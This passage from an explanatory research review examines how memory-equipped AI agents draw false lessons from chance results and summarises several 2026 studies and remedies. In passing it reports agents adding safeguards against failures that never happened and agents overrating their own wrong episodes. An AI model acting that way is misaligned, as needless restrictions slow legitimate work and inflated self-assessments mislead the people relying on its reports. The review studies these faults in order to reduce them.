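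Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool had just succeeded, models chose it again 0.4 per cent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with the irrelevant fact. The models therefore showed little sign of the process Skinner described, in which an accidental reward strengthens an act. The result after failures is closer to the hot stove effect, in which a learner avoids a good option after bad luck with it.

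Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and write recovery procedures, which presupposes that something needs to change. After a lucky success, the log contains evidence against the worse tool. The scripts may also have contributed, because the agent in them gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

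### Which models carried the luck forward

A chance failure affected the next decision in six models: Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7. The effect stayed below a preset bound of 10 points in the other five. When they had the lesson, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 5 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Luna 3 per cent.

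In one example, the better tool failed during a backup job, and Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the other tool in the same run if the first one fails. In the next session, it applied this advice to a new run and started with the worse tool, although the log showed success rates of 85 per cent for the better tool and 54 per cent for the worse one. When given the irrelevant fact, Qwen chose the better tool and explained that the earlier failure did not affect an independent run. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote in one of its lessons that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

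Searching for the worse tool's name would be a poor way to find the harmful lessons. Claude Opus named that tool in 67 per cent of its lessons after failures but never chose it, while Grok chose it 10.5 per cent of the time although none of its lessons named it. Resistance to planted instructions was also a poor predictor of whether a model would follow its own misleading lessons. Kimi and Grok both followed theirs, though they almost always ignored the bare order to use the worse tool.

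Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instructions. One added a note asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand. The other used the same instructions after successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. Averaged over all 11 models, the note reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent, and the single set of instructions reduced them to 3.1 per cent. The benefit varied widely among the six models that had carried the luck forward:

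| Model | Original instructions | With the note | Single set of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

Failures in this experiment never meant that a tool had become worse, so the same remedies might make an agent slower to notice a tool that has broken.

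### Habit or inference?

The mistake in these experiments looks like a bad inference. No reward had strengthened the choice of the worse tool, and the same lesson had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded. The models also gave reasons for switching. The effect was smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent, as one would expect if the choice depended on a belief, but this comparison is only suggestive because it involves different worlds. The experiment also does not distinguish between a writer who draws the wrong lesson and a reader who applies a sound one in the wrong place.

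Each lesson affected only one choice, and the model named a tool without running it, so the experiment could not show whether the mistake would persist. A simple calculation suggests how it might. Suppose that an agent always switches tools after a failure, and that the tools succeed 85 and 60 per cent of the time. It leaves the better tool after 15 per cent of its uses and the worse tool after 40 per cent, so it uses the better one

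40 / (15 + 40) = 73 per cent of the time

Its overall success rate is then 78 per cent, compared with 85 if it always used the better tool.

Half of the agent's switches go from the better tool to the worse one and half go the other way, so the run after a switch succeeds 72.5 per cent of the time, the average of 85 and 60. Staying with the same tool after each of those failures would have produced the same success rate. Switching after a failure therefore has a contingency of zero, although it seems to work nearly three times in four. An agent that took those successes as support for switching, and never tried staying, would meet all three conditions for superstitious learning.

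Other recent studies have found related faults in longer loops. According to Nakayashiki, one study of self-improving agents found that the agents' results depended heavily on task order, and that evaluator errors produced false memories. Another found that agents scoring their own work overrate wrong episodes and then reuse them. In a third, agents improving their own control code added safeguards against failures that had never happened, partly because their instructions presupposed failures.

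### Coincidences in stored experience

A memory can mislead an agent even if every record in it is accurate. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes three ways in which a stored detail can become linked to an act without causing it to succeed:

- *Explicit confounding*: a recorded factor influences both the memory and the right act. Heating tasks bring up memories that mention a microwave, and they also require going to the microwave. The agent may then go there whenever a memory mentions one.
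- *Unmeasured confounding*: the common cause is missing from the record. For example, a user's unstated preference may affect both what the agent stores and what it should do.
- *Collider bias*: the rule for storing memories creates the link. Suppose an agent stores a run only if it was unusual or successful. Every ordinary run in its memory is then a success, so ordinary methods seem never to fail.

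The paper used four existing sets of tasks to build tests around such patterns. One set, ALFWorld, consists of household tasks that an agent carries out through text. The table shows the ALFWorld results for the model Qwen3.6-27B with and without A-Mem, a system that retrieves notes similar in meaning to the current task.

| | Without memory | With A-Mem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original tasks | 51.9 per cent | 76.3 per cent |
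| Reliance on explicit confounding | 10.6 per cent | 39.5 per cent |
| Reliance on unmeasured confounding | 7.3 per cent | 61.8 per cent |
| Reliance on collider bias | 15.8 per cent | 33.2 per cent |

Memory increased both accuracy and reliance on false patterns, because the same search finds both useful and misleading notes. Some of the added reliance was inevitable, since an agent without memory has no stored notes to mislead it. The test questions were also designed to trigger the patterns, so the percentages do not measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work.

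*The Trap of Trajectory* also proposes a remedy called CAMEL. Memory systems often represent each note as a list of numbers, with similar lists for notes that have similar meanings. CAMEL subtracts from each list the average of the lists for notes written in the same setting. Suppose an agent writes two notes at a kitchen counter, represented by (3, 5) and (1, 5), where the second number reflects the counter. Their average is (2, 5), and subtracting it leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The counter then no longer affects which note the system retrieves.

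CAMEL also stores notes according to how new they are, regardless of whether the run succeeded, so that selective storage does not create false links. When it retrieves notes, it favours those whose relevance changes little when irrelevant features of the task change. With Llama 4 and the memory system G-Memory, CAMEL reduced reliance on unmeasured confounding in ALFWorld from 57.6 to 38.3 per cent, while accuracy rose from 83.4 to 91.0 per cent. With another system, AriGraph, reliance fell from 61.8 to 42.5 per cent and accuracy rose from 71.6 to 83.2 per cent. With both systems, the agents still followed patterns produced by such confounding in about two cases out of five.

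An agent that goes to the microwave because a note mentions one resembles the language model that learned to search the web whenever it saw a meaningless label. Training built that model's tendency into its weights, but the agent's tendency comes from notes in its prompt, so retrieving different notes can change its behaviour immediately. The agent is making a bad inference from a biased sample. If it acts on that inference and stores the result, it adds another record in which the same detail and action occur together, and its own behaviour begins to sustain the error.

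An agent's answers may not reveal such an error, because a false belief can produce the right answer in familiar conditions. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the circumstances of a question and examined the model's internal activity. For example, a driving system with memories only of American roads might be asked about Britain. If its internal activity hardly changes even though the right answer does, the memory is probably misleading it. In their tests, this method ranked a false memory as more suspicious than a sound one 76 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

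### Thirty hours of notes

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, ran the whole loop for much longer. They placed 13 copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, blocks, a rock and a ring. They gave the agents no task or reward, only an instruction to be curious and explore. Every hour they reset the island and the model's working context but kept the agent's text files, so an agent could carry forward only what it had written down.

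After 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four tasks and compared it with new agents that had no notes. The experienced agents generally did better. For example, when asked to put objects on the island's highest point, they placed 10.3 on average, while the new agents placed 3.5. But when asked to build the tallest tower they could, two experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, shorter than any new agent's.

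One of the weakest tower builders had written, falsely, that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of the claim from its files and ran the edited and original versions five times each. The edited version built significantly taller towers. Another agent had never recorded how to jump onto raised ground and never reached any during the 30 hours or in the tests.

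A different agent corrected itself. It had recorded as fact in its notes that it could not put the rock down. It tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and then used the rock to reach the island's highest point. The discovery owed as much to chance as to deliberate testing, but nothing in the agent's design prevented it from retesting an old claim.

The preference for throwing blocks behaved like a belief rather than a habit, because deleting a few sentences weakened it without retraining. The agent could still act as if from habit, since it read the same false claim every hour and had little reason to try placing blocks. The agents had no assigned reward, so this is not a clear case of superstitious learning.

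### Errors that feed on themselves

Deleting a false note works only if the agent has not copied the error elsewhere. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied agents that answer questions from a store of records and add their answers to it. Nothing ever leaves the store. If it holds n records and a share f of them are false, the expected share changes by approximately

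(chance that the next record is false − f) / n

Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 records are false. If the next record it adds has a 70 per cent chance of being false, the expected share of false records rises to 60.7/101, or 60.1 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the share falls slightly. The agent becomes more likely to copy an error as it retrieves more false records, so whichever kind of record is slightly more common, true or false, tends to become more so.

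In 220 runs that started with 90 per cent of records false, most stores ended either mostly true or almost entirely false. Only 3.6 per cent ended between about 31 and 51 per cent false, compared with the 20.6 per cent expected from an even spread. Having learned the truth in training reduced copying but did not prevent it. When every retrieved record about a real fact was false, models repeated the error 71 per cent of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41 per cent for those they had learned best.

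Chen and colleagues also tried admitting new records only if they passed a consistency check. This made the problem worse, because most of the existing records were already false. The store became about 99 per cent false with every model. Adding verified records was more useful, but their timing mattered more than their number. These results apply to records retrieved at random. When records were ranked by similarity instead, the share of stores taken over by errors changed by 50 percentage points.

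This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a program treats its own choice as evidence. Suppose records are right 80 per cent of the time and a question has two possible answers. Five independent records that agree multiply the odds of their answer by 4⁵, or 1,024. If the agent copied four of them from the fifth, all five together should multiply the odds by only 4. An agent that forgets where its records came from can become almost certain of something it has only repeated to itself. No reward is involved, so this is a bad inference and not a superstition, although the agent's own behaviour keeps it going.

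Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error could return after the agent deletes it, which they call *error reproduction*. A false rule influences the agent's actions, which the system records. When the agent later draws lessons from those records, it may write the same rule again.

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records of past runs but not the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent can use similar records directly or write guidance based on successes or failures, which it discards after the task. It chooses between these options by comparing their past results on similar tasks, and it gives a bonus to those it has tried less often so that an unlucky start does not rule out a useful option.

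Wang and colleagues tested three models on three sets of tasks. Average success was 59.9 per cent with Anti-Persistence, 53.5 per cent with stored records alone and 49.0 per cent with stored lessons alone. ReAct, a standard agent that keeps nothing between tasks, averaged about 41 per cent, so even stored lessons alone were better on average than no memory.

They also compared versions that wrote the same kind of guidance but either discarded or kept it:

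| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 per cent | 26.7 per cent |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 per cent | 34.0 per cent |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 per cent | 92.7 per cent |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 per cent | 47.3 per cent |

The table shows that keeping guidance did harm in these settings, but it does not show that false rules caused the harm. True advice written for one task can still distract an agent in another. In a further test on WebShop, a set of online shopping tasks, another model screened the lessons before the agent stored them. Screening raised the success rate from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent for an agent that relied on stored lessons. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent.

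The direct evidence for error reproduction is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as suspect if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it did not. Lessons drawn from runs influenced by suspect lessons were usually more likely to be suspect, by as much as 55 percentage points in one setting. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly for difficult tasks. Those lessons, and the lessons drawn from those runs, would look harmful even if they caused no failures.

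If error reproduction does occur, it combines a bad inference with something close to a habit. The agent states a false rule, acts on it, and keeps repeating the behaviour after the rule is gone. Correcting the rule would not be enough, because the records would still contain the behaviour the rule produced. Anti-Persistence has the same weakness, since temporary guidance also influences the runs the agent stores.

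### Testing a lesson before keeping it

The simplest protection against learning from a chance result is to look at several results. *Memory as Belief* (2026) instructs a model to write lessons from several attempts at the same question, each marked as a success or a failure, and to prefer rules that distinguish the two. A tool that succeeds 85 per cent of the time fails about once in seven runs, but fails three times in a row only about once in 300.

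Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, go further and treat every new lesson as a hypothesis. The agent must state when the lesson applies, what it should do differently, what effect to expect and how to check for it. The system then adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's scores with and without it on three groups of tasks:

- eight tasks where the lesson should help
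- 16 tasks designed to expose cases where it does not apply or backfires
- 16 tasks that the agent could already do

The agent keeps the lesson if it raises the average score on the first group by at least three points, fails on no more than 5 per cent of the second group, and lowers the average score on the third group by no more than one point. If the lesson helps but fails in a distinct set of cases, the system narrows the lesson's scope once and tests it again. Otherwise the system rejects it.

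The system runs the same tasks with and without each lesson, which comes close to measuring the lesson's contingency. In one run, it kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped where they were supposed to but did harm elsewhere. A system that checked only for improvement would have accepted these 101. They failed on 22.8 per cent of the tasks designed to expose problems, compared with 1.3 per cent for the lessons the system kept.

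Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the tasks designed to expose problems, harmful lessons rose from 3.6 to 10.6 per cent of those kept, and success on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, fell from 39.8 to 37.4 per cent. Success was lower still, at 36.7 per cent, when a language model's judgement of the lessons replaced the tests, so reasoning about whether a lesson was sound worked less well than trying it out.

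The tests are small enough for a bad lesson to pass by luck. One failure in 16 is 6.25 per cent, which is above the allowed failure rate, so a lesson must get through the second group without any failures. A lesson that fails in 10 per cent of such cases still has a 19 per cent chance (0.9¹⁶) of passing. Tang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a version that uses confidence limits, but the system would need about 59 tasks without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is at most 5 per cent.

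A useless lesson can pass the first group even more easily. Suppose the agent normally succeeds half the time and runs each of the eight tasks once with the lesson and once without. The lesson passes if the agent succeeds on at least one more task with it than without it, which happens by chance 40 per cent of the time. The other two groups mainly test for harm, so a harmless superstition could still enter the memory. The system monitors the lessons it keeps and stops using those that repeatedly fail, but a useless lesson that never causes a failure would remain.
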